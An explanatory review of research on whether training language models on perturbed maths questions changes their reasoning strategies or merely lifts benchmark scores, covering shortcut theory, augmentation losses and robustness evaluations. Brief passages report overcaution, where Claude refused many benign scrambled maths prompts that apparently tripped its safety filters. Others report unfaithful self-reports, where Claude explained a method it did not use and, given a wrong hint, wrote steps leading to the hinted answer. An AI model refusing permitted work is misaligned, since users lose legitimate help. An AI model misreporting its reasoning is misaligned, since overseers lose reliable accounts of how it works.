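# Whether data augmentation changes how models reason or only raises benchmark scores

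## Data augmentation, benchmark scores and reasoning strategies

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of existing examples to a model's training data. For language models, the copies are often maths or reasoning questions with different numbers, an extra irrelevant sentence or a misleading hint. Models trained on these copies usually score better on questions altered in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether the training changes how a model works out its answers or only teaches it to cope with that kind of alteration.

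### How developers train and test models

A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts those weights, example by example, to bring the output closer to a target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into pre-training, where the model learns general patterns from huge amounts of varied text, and post-training, which refines the resulting "base model". Fine-tuning is a form of post-training that uses a smaller, chosen data set, such as worked solutions to maths problems. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. When the reward comes from a checker that finds the final answer correct, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checker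 that looks only at the final answer gives a bad procedure that reaches the right answer the same reward as a good one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually its accuracy, the share it gets right. Many of the altered questions in this field are adapted from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Current models mostly write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This helps on problems that take several steps.

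*AdaR* (2025) compared two reinforcement-learning runs. One used 9,000 ordinary maths problems, and the other used 2,250 problems, each in four versions with different values but the same solution logic. On tests from outside the training domain, the ordinary run scored 37.2% and the augmented run 49.9%. That is a large gain from a quarter as many distinct problems, but the two scores alone don't show what the model does differently.

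### Three kinds of altered question

Researchers call a change to a question a perturbation. A perturbation family is the set of changes that one recipe, such as swapping numbers, produces. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) also grades the changes in each family by severity, so a test can add a little irrelevant text or a lot. An adversarial perturbation is one chosen because it makes a model fail, although the question remains answerable.

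For later experiments, the most important feature of a change to a problem is its effect on the correct answer. The change can keep the answer the same, alter it, or leave the question intact and add something false beside it. Here is one short problem in each form.

| Effect of the change | Recipe | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | Nina picks 6 pears. Omar picks 3 more pears than Nina. How many pears do Nina and Omar pick together? | 15 |
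| Keeps the answer | Rephrasing | Nina picks 6 pears and Omar beats her by 3. What is their total? | 15 |
| Keeps the answer | Distractor | The original, with "Liz picks 4 plums." just before the question | 15 |
| Changes the answer | New numbers | The original, with 8 for 6 and 5 for 3 | 21 |
| Changes the answer | Minimal edit | The original, with "3 fewer" for "3 more" | 9 |
| Corrupts the context | Misleading hint | The original, then "Hint: just add the two numbers." | 15 |
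| Corrupts the context | False step | The original, then "Omar picks 6 + 3 = 10 pears, so together they pick" | 15 |

Problems can be changed without altering their answers, in ways that range from trivial to bizarre. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) swapped the characters' names in GSM8K problems, or rewrote "$5" as "5 dollars". In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and included the decoding rule in the prompt. The leading commercial models mostly handled these changes well, except Claude, which refused many of the prompts. Scores for models with downloadable weights fell by up to 54% on average across the 13 changes.

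A distractor is added information that does not affect the correct answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made 58,052 variants of 100 easy GSM8K problems, each with one distractor sentence added. In 2024, other researchers found that irrelevant clauses lowered the maths scores of newer models too.

If a change to a problem alters the answer, someone has to work out the new one. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) automates this with a pipeline that extracts the problem's symbolic structure, picks new numbers within limits and recalculates the answer. The altered problems expose a model that has memorised the original answer. But as Golikov and colleagues point out, a model may fail on new numbers because of an arithmetic slip rather than faulty logic. Minimal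 edits also work on true-or-false tasks. In *NumPert* (2025), a small change to a number makes a true claim false, and a model that still outputs "true" has missed the change.

Corrupting the context tests whether a model still reasons from the problem when the surrounding text contains an error. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of a GSM8K solution and asked them to complete it. Small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy when those steps included a false equation. They lost only about 10% when the correct equation stayed in place and was followed by a wrong one attributed to the problem's author. Larger models lost less accuracy in both cases.

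### What a reasoning strategy is

A reasoning strategy is the procedure a model uses to get from question to answer. For the pear problem, one procedure works out Omar's count, 6 + 3 = 9, and adds Nina's 6 to get 15. A cruder one doubles the first number in the text and adds every other number, which also gives 15 (2 × 6 + 3). If Nina has *a* pears and the difference is *b*, the procedures compute *a* + (*a* + *b*) and 2*a* + *b*, which are always equal, so both would score the same on a thousand copies of the problem with new numbers. If "more" is changed to "fewer", the first procedure gives 9 but the doubling rule still gives 15. If Liz's plums are added, the first procedure still gives 15 but the doubling rule gives 19.

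The doubling rule is a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Whether a model follows a shortcut therefore depends partly on how it would handle inputs it has not seen, including ones nobody has written yet.

The rest of the definition concerns the model's internal states, the numbers the network computes between question and answer. A model that works out Omar's count should have a state equivalent to 9 partway through, whereas the doubling rule doesn't require one. If a researcher could find that state and overwrite it with a 10, the answer should change to 16. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment of this type, in which the model was asked for the capital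 of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its output changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Models sometimes use internal procedures that few people would guess. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that the small model Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by turning August into 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14 and converting the result to February. The model uses the same internal addition mechanism for ordinary sums and days of the week, and altering the mechanism's output changed which month the model named. The researchers had to push the output far beyond its naturally occurring values, and they call their account incomplete. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Internal evidence is therefore partial, and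 so is evidence from unseen inputs, since nobody can test them all. A claim about strategy is strongest when both kinds of evidence support it.

A model can score well on a benchmark without using the reasoning the benchmark is meant to test. Cognitive scientists separate performance, the observed result, from competence, the ability being tested. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as text, got 75.6% right, against 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a stated rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, against about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of people's rules.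 In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the middle colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the rarest colour codes, sort them as numbers and return the second smallest, which happened to give the correct answer.

The models wrote those rules themselves, and a model's written explanation can differ from the procedure it used to reach an answer. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel internal paths, one approximating the sum and another determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the 1. On a harder problem with an incorrect hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer and wrote steps that led to it. The altered copies used in augmentation often come with worked solutions, so fine-tuning on them could teach a model to write "the plums are irrelevant" without changing how it arrives at 15.

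### Three explanations of a higher score

In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several models on word problems with irrelevant quantities added. Scores on such problems rose by about 8% on average, which the researchers interpreted as the models getting better at identifying relevant data. On the simpler problems, Llama-2 7B scored 42.6% after fine-tuning on ordinary problems and 50.8% after fine-tuning on altered ones.

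However, their recipe for the training copies did not allow any added quantity to share a physical unit with the original quantities. A model could therefore solve these copies by ignoring every number whose unit does not match the question. The researchers wrote the test problems by hand, and in a few of them an added quantity does share a unit with an original one. For example, one problem asks about brown sugar for brownies and also mentions brown sugar for cookies. Only 8 of the 60 test problems in the simple set are of this type, so a model that relied on units could not get full marks, but it could easily gain five problems.

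The pear problem makes the alternatives concrete. Suppose that a model answers 19 to the version with Liz's plums. After training on many problems with distractors of that sort, it answers 15. Any of the following could have happened:

- The old strategy was the doubling rule, and training replaced it. The model now works out the two counts that the question asks for.
- The model still doubles and adds, but training fitted a new shortcut to the perturbation: skip any number that counts something other than pears. In the same way, a reading-comprehension model that researchers retrained on passages with a misleading last sentence learned to ignore the last sentence.
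- The model could already work out the two counts, and did so on some tries, while on others it added in everything. Training made it use the same mechanism more reliably.

All three models pass the plum test. Telling them apart requires testing them on a held-out perturbation, a type absent from training, and checking how the model behaved before augmentation. The held-out perturbation could have Liz pick 4 pears instead of 4 plums.

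| What training did | "Liz picks 4 plums", after training | "Liz picks 4 pears", after training | "Liz picks 4 plums", many tries before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the old strategy | 15 | 15 | 19 almost every time |
| Fitted a new shortcut | 15 | 19 | 19 almost every time |
| Made the same mechanism more reliable | 15 | 15, or a mix of 15 and 19 if the reliability does not carry over | A mix of 15 and 19 |

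The last column matters because a score based on one try per question doesn't show how consistently a model solves each problem. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A benchmark score of 50% could come from a model that always solves half the problems and never the others, or from one that solves every problem half the time. With ten tries per problem, the first model still solves 50% of them, while the second solves about 99.9%.

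There is good evidence that models can fail on problems with distractors because they are unreliable, not because they lack the ability to solve them. Shi and colleagues found that models performed very inconsistently across versions of the same problem. Of the problems that a model solved in their original form, it could solve no more than 18% under every distractor. Yet with 20 tries per question, at least one answer was correct in up to 99.7% of cases, though the problems were easy and this figure is weak evidence about hard ones. A one-line instruction that the model could ignore irrelevant information also raised its accuracy without changing its weights, which suggests that it had some ability to handle distractors before any training on them.

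Post-training in general often seems to work this way. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on tasks that require several rounds of tool use, with 128 tries per task. For Google's Gemma 4 31B on a simulated shopping benchmark, post-training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%. The post-trained model did better on a single try, but given enough tries the base model solved more tasks. This shows how a score can rise because a model becomes more reliable. None of the training was specifically data augmentation, however, so the result doesn't settle what happens with altered questions. A real gain may also be mixed, with the model using a shortcut on some problems and a better procedure on others.

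Someone who relies on a model should expect different behavior from it depending on which explanation is correct. For example, an insurer may receive letters full of sums of money that have no bearing on the claim, and these could mislead the model. The insurer would usually detect this weakness from the robustness gap, which is accuracy on original questions minus accuracy on their altered versions. Training on distractors can close that gap under any of the three explanations. If it does so by fitting a shortcut, the insurer can no longer detect the weakness this way, and the model may still fail when a letter mentions an irrelevant sum in the same currency and sentence as the relevant one. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in use.

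If training only made an existing mechanism more reliable, the insurer can expect fewer mistakes on letters the old model sometimes got right, but little help with letters it never got right. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer may also help less than before. If training instead replaced the model's strategy, good results should extend to letters unlike any in the training data. Testing for this requires kinds of alteration that were absent from training. *Seirênes* (2026), for example, trains models against misleading hints, then tests them on restructured maths problems and on irrelevant sentences. An insurer whose letters all follow the pattern of the training copies could accept a model that relies on the shortcut.

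## Theory of when altered training data rules out a shortcut

### The loss that augmentation minimises

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, write the loss under augmentation as an average over examples and over the transformations that a recipe can apply to them. For a finite set of transformations, their formula becomes:

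*R*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ⱼ *L*(θ, *g*ⱼ(*z*ᵢ))

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- *n* is the number of original examples, and *z*ᵢ is example number *i*, a question together with its correct answer.
- *g*ⱼ is transformation number *j*, such as "insert a sentence about Liz's plums before the question". It also updates the answer if the change requires that. One of the transformations can be "change nothing".
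- *q*ⱼ is the probability that the recipe picks transformation *j*. These probabilities add up to 1.
- *L* is the loss on a single altered example, and *R* is the average that training tries to make small.

When an example comes up in training, the program usually draws one transformation at random and adjusts the weights on that copy rather than on every copy. Chen and colleagues show that these adjustments are, on average, the ones that would lower *R*(θ).

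Their further theorems assume that altered examples are distributed like the originals, as slightly shifted photos of cats are. Under that assumption, averaging over transformations makes the trained model depend less on which examples were in the training set. Augmentation can therefore raise a score as extra data would, without removing any shortcut. Questions with distractors don't fit the assumption, because ordinary questions seldom contain distractors. The formula still describes training on questions with distractors, but the theorems don't guarantee that the model will depend less on the choice of training examples.

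### Shortcuts that survive

If *L* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, *R* is the share of altered copies that a rule gets wrong. The intended procedure gets none wrong, so its *R* is 0, the lowest possible value. A shortcut that also answers every copy correctly has an *R* of 0 too, so minimising *R* does not favour either one. Augmentation penalises a shortcut only for wrong answers on questions that the recipe can produce.

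The argument also holds for the losses developers use in practice, which depend on probabilities rather than on whether answers are right or wrong. The weights affect *R* only through the model's outputs on the copies, so two models whose outputs on them match have the same loss.

Whether altered data rules out a shortcut depends heavily on the recipe, as a longer version of the pear problem shows. "Nina picks 6 pears. Omar picks 3 more pears than Nina. Nina eats 2 pears. Omar gives away 1 pear. How many pears do Nina and Omar have left?" The answer is 12. Suppose every ordinary problem in the training data has four sentences before the question, and the recipe adds a fifth, "Liz picks 4 plums."

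If the recipe always puts the plums last, a model can follow the rule "when there are five sentences, drop the last one and use the rest" and be right every time, just as a model that judges relevance would be. Putting the plums in one of five positions at random makes the rule right only one time in five. In the other cases, a model following the rule drops Omar's gift, keeps the plums and answers 17.

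The penalty also depends on how much of the data the recipe alters. If the recipe alters only 5%, the rule still gets the other 95% right, along with a fifth of the altered problems. Its accuracy is 95% + 1% = 96%, so judging relevance instead would gain at most 4 percentage points.

| Rule for problems with five sentences | All data altered, plums last | All data altered, random position | 5% of data altered, random position |
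|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which sentences are relevant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use every sentence | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Drop the last sentence | 100% | 20% | 96% |
| Drop any sentence about a person the question does not name | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A four-point drop in accuracy can understate the training pressure against the shortcut. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. A model that follows the last-sentence rule very confidently might have *p* = 0.001 when the rule fails, which gives a loss of 6.9 on each such problem, or about 0.28 averaged over all the data. But the model can avoid most of this loss by spreading its probability evenly over the five answers it would get by dropping each sentence in turn. Its loss is then ln 5 ≈ 1.6 on each altered problem, or 0.08 averaged over all the data.

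The last row of the table is a second shortcut, which random placement does not rule out. The question names Nina and Omar but not Liz, so a model can ignore Liz's sentence wherever it appears. This rule fails on "Omar picks 4 plums", where it keeps the plums and answers 16. It also fails if Liz takes 2 of Nina's pears, since that sentence matters. A developer could add such cases to the recipe, but the rule about units from the previous section might still fit the data. Any recipe that cannot produce every possible question allows some wrong rule to score perfectly on the questions it does produce. The loss alone does not determine whether a real model would learn that rule.

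### Removing one shortcut at a time

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses a linear model to analyze what happens when altered data removes some shortcuts and leaves others. A linear model adds up weighted cues and decides by the sign of the total. For example, such a model might use three cues to decide whether a sentence is relevant: its meaning, which points the right way in 85% of the training data; whether it names the same person as the question (90%); and its position (80%). The cues go wrong independently.

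With unlimited data, training gives a weight of ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) to a cue that is right with probability *u*. The meaning cue therefore gets a weight of 1.7, the name cue 2.2 and the position cue 1.4. If the recipe randomises a cue in every training example, that cue's weight drops to zero. Alavi proves that the weights of the other cues do not change.

When the name favours the wrong label but meaning and position favour the right one, the total is 1.7 − 2.2 + 1.4 = 0.9, so the model classifies the sentence correctly. If the developer randomises position, the total falls to 1.7 − 2.2 = −0.5 and the model gets the sentence wrong, because the position shortcut had been compensating for the name shortcut. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, because suppressing one shortcut brings out another.

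If the developer randomises the name instead, meaning outweighs position by 1.7 to 1.4. The model is then right whenever the meaning cue is right, even though it still uses a shortcut. So augmentation can make the answers dependable without removing every shortcut, as long as the remaining shortcuts are weaker, in total, than the feature that matters. Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst combination of misleading cues never falls as the recipe covers more cues.

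Altering only part of the data greatly weakens these results. Randomising the name in 5% of examples leaves that cue right 88% of the time and lowers its weight only from 2.2 to 2.0.

Alavi tested the theory on an image network that learned to tell cats from dogs in photos with eight artificial cues added, such as a border or a colour tint. Randomising four of the cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on photos where only the other cues were misleading. Language models are very different from this network, but augmentation in general may carry the same risk that training on one perturbation family makes a model worse on a held-out one.

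Mistakes in the altered data can also lower accuracy. In another test, a network was trained to classify birds using a recipe that randomised the background but left a watermark the network could use as a shortcut. When 5% of the edits swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the old label, accuracy on the worst group of photos fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The equivalent mistake in maths data is to change the numbers in a problem and recalculate the answer incorrectly.

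These theorems describe the end result of training, but a network may learn a shortcut well before then. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this happens in a simple problem based on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A theory of what a model learns must therefore cover the network and its training as well as the data.

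### Template tasks and new symbols

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, provide a theory of this kind for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They study template tasks. A template is a string in which some places are wildcards, written here as Greek letters. For example:

- "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)" has the label +1.
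- "α = 1; β = −1; print(β)" has the label −1.

The training data replaces α and β with variable names, and the test uses names that never appeared in training. Word problems can also have templates, such as "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?", with the label 5. Training on a template with many different names is a form of data augmentation.

A model that memorised every training string would have a perfect training loss but fail on new names. The surviving-shortcut argument therefore cannot show that a model will learn the template. To show that, Boix-Adserà and colleagues had to prove that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights step by step, leads a transformer to a rule that works on new names.

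Their theorem depends on how varied the symbols are, which they measure with a number ρ. For each template, they take the probability that a given symbol appears among the substitutions. ρ is 1 divided by the largest such probability. If a recipe fills two wildcards from 100 equally likely names, each name appears with probability 2/100, so ρ is 50. With *n* training examples, the model's error on any string that fits a template, including one with new symbols, is at most:

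*C*√(ln(1/δ)/*n*) + *C*√(1/ρ)

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−*cn*), where δ is a failure rate the reader can choose. The constants *C* and *c* depend on the task but not on *n* or ρ. The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the second shrinks only when the symbols become more varied. Even after a million examples, the second term stays at about 0.14*C* with 100 names, compared with about 0.014*C* with 10,000 names. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that a model trained on few names must fail.

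The simplest template task shows why the type of network matters. Strings like AA have the label +1, strings like AB have the label −1, and the test string is CC. An older, fully connected network compares two strings by how many positions hold the same symbol. CC shares no symbols with AA or AB, so the network has no basis for choosing a label. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such networks fail on new symbols however much data they get. A transformer also has attention heads, components that compare the symbols within a string with each other. They can detect a repeated symbol, whichever symbol it is, so the model can treat CC like AA.

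The proof also suggested a way to make transformers learn these tasks from less data. An attention head scores pairs of positions using a product of two learned matrices, *W*_K *W*_Qᵀ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added *aI* to this product, where *I* is the identity matrix and *a* is a trainable number for each head. This helps the head detect when two positions hold the same symbol. On several template tasks, the modified transformers needed about a tenth of the data.

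The theorem covers a much simpler system than a language model:

- The transformer has one layer and is infinitely wide, and training adjusts only its final weights. The rest stay at their random starting values.
- It outputs a number and learns from the squared error, whereas a language model predicts the next piece of text. The proof also uses a cosine function inside the network, for mathematical convenience.
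- The data comes from a finite list of templates, and no string fits more than one of them. Ordinary text has no such list.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues found the same improvement with more data when they trained all the weights of small transformers, so the result does not depend entirely on these simplifications. But the test strings always come from the training templates. Adding a distractor to a word problem creates a new template, which the theorem does not cover. At most, the theorem supports the idea that swapping names can teach a model to handle other names.

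Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extend the theory to classification and show that, even for new names, two data sets with the same ρ can lead to different results. The results also depend on which examples share symbols. They point out that fixed words such as "if" and "print" create similarities between examples that swapping names cannot remove. A recipe that changes only names and numbers likewise leaves the problem's wording in place.

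Tasks in which the model must output a new symbol are harder. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that large transformers fail even to copy one, and propose a second extra number per head as a remedy. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found that a similar remedy is not enough when a problem contains several new symbols. They trained 10-layer transformers on logic problems with written reasoning. During training, the vectors that represent unused symbols became almost identical, so the model could hardly tell new symbols apart. Freezing these vectors or periodically resetting them restored good performance when the training symbols were varied enough. A model can therefore fail on an altered problem because it confuses the symbols, even if it has learned the right steps. Common names and numbers should cause less trouble, since a language model has seen them many times.

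### Edits that change the answer

Counterfactually augmented data is training data made by minimally editing examples so that the correct answer changes. For one such data set, people edited film reviews just enough to turn positive ones negative and negative ones positive. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive, although both only describe a genre. The editors left "horror" in place, so each review containing it has a counterpart with the same word and the opposite label, and the rule "horror means negative" is right on exactly one review in each pair.

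Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small causal model to explain why a classifier relies on such words in the first place. A hidden factor *z* influences two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but only *x*₁ affects the label *y*:

- *x*₁ = *bz* + noise
- *x*₂ = *cz* + noise
- *y* = *ax*₁ + noise

In the film example, *x*₁ would be the words that express an opinion, and *x*₂ the words for the genre. If a linear model is given *x*₁ exactly, it assigns a weight of *a* to *x*₁ and zero to *x*₂. If it is given only a noisy version of *x*₁, *x*₂ becomes useful because it carries information about *z* and therefore about *x*₁.

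If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, *z* and every noise term have variance 1, and the blur has variance *s*, the formulas that Kaushik and colleagues derive give *x*₁ a weight of 3/(3 + 2*s*) and *x*₂ a weight of *s*/(3 + 2*s*). Without blur, the weights are 1 and 0. At *s* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at *s* = 3 the model relies on both features equally. Although the words of a review are not blurred, Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents meaning imperfectly, which has a similar effect.

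Editing works in this model because the editor sets *x*₁ directly, which cuts its link to *z*. The genre words then carry no information about the label, so the best weight for them is zero even if *x*₁ is still blurred. The same is true if causation runs the other way and a reviewer's opinion determines the words. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) gives a related guarantee that covers only a chosen attribute of the text. If that attribute is evenly distributed and independent of the label, the best classifier for that data also has the best worst-case performance when the link between the attribute and the label changes.

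Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge that real text is less tidy than their two-feature model. Their experiments fit the analysis's main prediction. Replacing the words that people had marked as decisive with random words usually reduced accuracy more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

The account also assumes that the edits cover everything that determines the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that otherwise a model can learn to ignore features that matter. Suppose the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true of a scene. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the editors only ever change the verb, the number stays the same while the label flips, so the number looks as irrelevant as "horror" does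 in the reviews, and a model trained on these pairs learns to ignore it.

Joshi and He prove that, in a linear model, such incomplete edits can be worse than no augmentation. They measure how far the trained model is from an ideal one that uses all the relevant features and no others. When the relevant and misleading features are equally strong, augmentation increases that distance if the edited features make up less than about 77% of the relevant signal. The figure is specific to their model, but the same problem could plausibly arise with maths problems. If every minimal edit changes "more" to "fewer", a model may learn to rely on those words and ignore other changes that matter just as much.

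### Different algorithms for the same function

Even an augmentation recipe that covered every possible question would not determine the procedure a model uses to answer them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of description. The computational level is the function from questions to answers, the algorithmic level is the series of steps that produces each answer, and the implementation level is the hardware or network that carries out those steps. The augmented loss depends only on the function, so it is the same for two models that compute that function through different steps.

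For example, one model could discard the plums and then count the pears, while another could add up all the fruit and subtract the plums at the end. If both identify relevant information perfectly, they give the same answer to every question and have the same loss on any data set, despite reasoning differently. Looking inside the network may not show which strategy it uses either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found two candidate algorithms that each fitted a small network perfectly.

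## What scores on altered questions can and cannot show

The same answers to altered questions can produce quite different scores, depending on how researchers add them up.

### Four scores from one set of answers

Suppose two models each attempt five problem families, where a family is an original problem and four altered versions of it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Original right, 4 of 4 altered right | Original right, 3 of 4 altered right |
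| Problem 4 | Original right, 0 of 4 altered right | Original right, 3 of 4 altered right |
| Problem 5 | Original wrong, 0 of 4 altered right | Original wrong, 0 of 4 altered right |
| Mean accuracy over altered versions | 12/20 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Robustness gap | 80% − 60% = 20 points | 80% − 60% = 20 points |
| Families solved in every version | 3/5 = 60% | 0/5 = 0% |
| LiMem | 0.8 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.2 | 0.8 × (1 − 0/4) = 0.8 |

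Both models have the same mean accuracy and robustness gap, but they fail in different ways. Model A solves either every altered version of a problem or none. Model B fails one version of every problem it can solve, so it is not reliable on any of them.

The last row is a memorisation score that Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, based on an analogy with students. A student who has memorised the practice problems does well on them but fails when a detail changes. The formula is:

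LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

Acc is accuracy on the original problems. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of the originals the model solved that it still solves when they are altered. A LiMem near 0 can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves nothing, so Xie and colleagues advise checking accuracy as well.

A high LiMem is also ambiguous, because it can come from occasional slips as well as memorisation. Model B has the higher score in the table, but it may make a slip on one question in four. Model A shows the clearer sign of memorisation, since it can solve problem 4 only in its original wording. If a model has memorised nothing and solves each version of each problem with probability *p*, its expected LiMem with *k* altered versions is *p*(1 − *p*^*k*). For *p* = 0.9, this is 0.31 with four altered versions and 0.09 with one, so scores from tests with different numbers of versions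 are not comparable.

One way to separate memorisation from slips is to compare problems from the training data with new ones. Slips should affect both about equally, while memorisation raises LiMem only on the training problems. Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on logic puzzles, generally found higher LiMem scores on the training puzzles than on new ones. When they altered a puzzle's logic, they made sure its solution changed, so that a memorised answer would be wrong.

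### GSM-Symbolic and ambiguous distractors

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple released in October 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Models' scores varied noticeably between versions of the same problem and tended to fall when the numbers changed. The largest drops, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that looked relevant but supposedly didn't affect the answer. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers took this as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

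A 2026 replication suggests a different explanation. Apple had not released the questions with added clauses, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write new distractors for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. The drop in accuracy on these questions closely matched the one Apple had reported. The replicators then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each distractor was truly irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 passed. On those 117, the accuracy of the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) fell by between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

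One rejected distractor, added to a question about how many points a basketball player scored, stated that officials had reviewed 3 of his baskets and confirmed them as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. Lowering the total is a sensible response to that clause, but a model that does so is marked wrong. Another rejected distractor gave last month's price for an item beside the current one. The distractors that passed were easier to dismiss, such as a remark that 4 of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls.

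Model improvements since 2024 can't explain the difference, because the replicators used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple ran its test. Ambiguity therefore probably accounts for much of the original drop, though this is hard to confirm because nobody outside Apple can audit the original questions.

The replication is weaker evidence that truly irrelevant information never misleads models. Clauses that seem to matter are more likely to be ambiguous, but also more likely to mislead a model that reasons badly. The audit discarded 88% of the distractors, and may have removed the hardest fair ones along with the ambiguous ones. A second auditor, a Claude Opus model, kept 36% of the distractors, and the two agreed only weakly (κ = 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drop in accuracy was close to zero with either auditor's selection.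 But with only 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way, so the test could easily miss a small effect.

Ambiguous distractors also distort the results of data augmentation. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of questions like the one about the basketball player, with answer keys that always ignore the added clause. The model will score higher on similar questions if it learns to ignore added clauses. It may then also ignore clauses that a careful reader would use, and part of its higher score would come from a habit that makes it worse at reading.

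### How recent models do on altered questions

Recent models lose little accuracy when only the names and numbers in grade-school problems change. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, on 1,000 pairs of original and GSM-Symbolic problems. It scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered versions. The 1.3-point gap is the net result of 18 problems the model solved only in the original form and 5 it solved only in the altered form. When the model instead wrote a Python program for each problem, the gap was similar, at 1.7 points, but almost twice as many results changed, with 31 problems going from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The gap alone does not show this difference.

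Flawed questions may cause some of the failures. In one problem, Allan buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the cannolis he already had, the ones he just bought, or both. Haiku 4.5 failed on 2 of the 11 altered versions when it reasoned in words. GSM-Symbolic also includes problems with no answer, such as one in which Andre catches six cod but the text gives the weights of only three.

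Harder problems and stranger alterations produce larger drops in scores. Golikov and colleagues scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, and scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 47% for Qwen3-30B, a model with downloadable weights. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attack. The test counts refusals and responses that run past the length limit as wrong answers.

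Even the real errors need not come from faulty mathematical reasoning. On one set of problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from decoding the text. Decoding also fills the context with the model's own working. To study the effect of a fuller context separately, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All the models with downloadable weights did worse on that problem than when they got it alone.

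Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, rewrote the story of a problem but kept its calculation and its answer. For example, a plague that infects people became a rumour that spreads. They produced variants of 100 GSM8K problems, checked all of them by hand and tested 14 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1. The average drop depended heavily on which variants they kept:

| Filter setting | Variants kept | Average drop |
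|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 points |
| Medium | 300 | 4.0 points |
| Strictest | 111 | 12.0 points |

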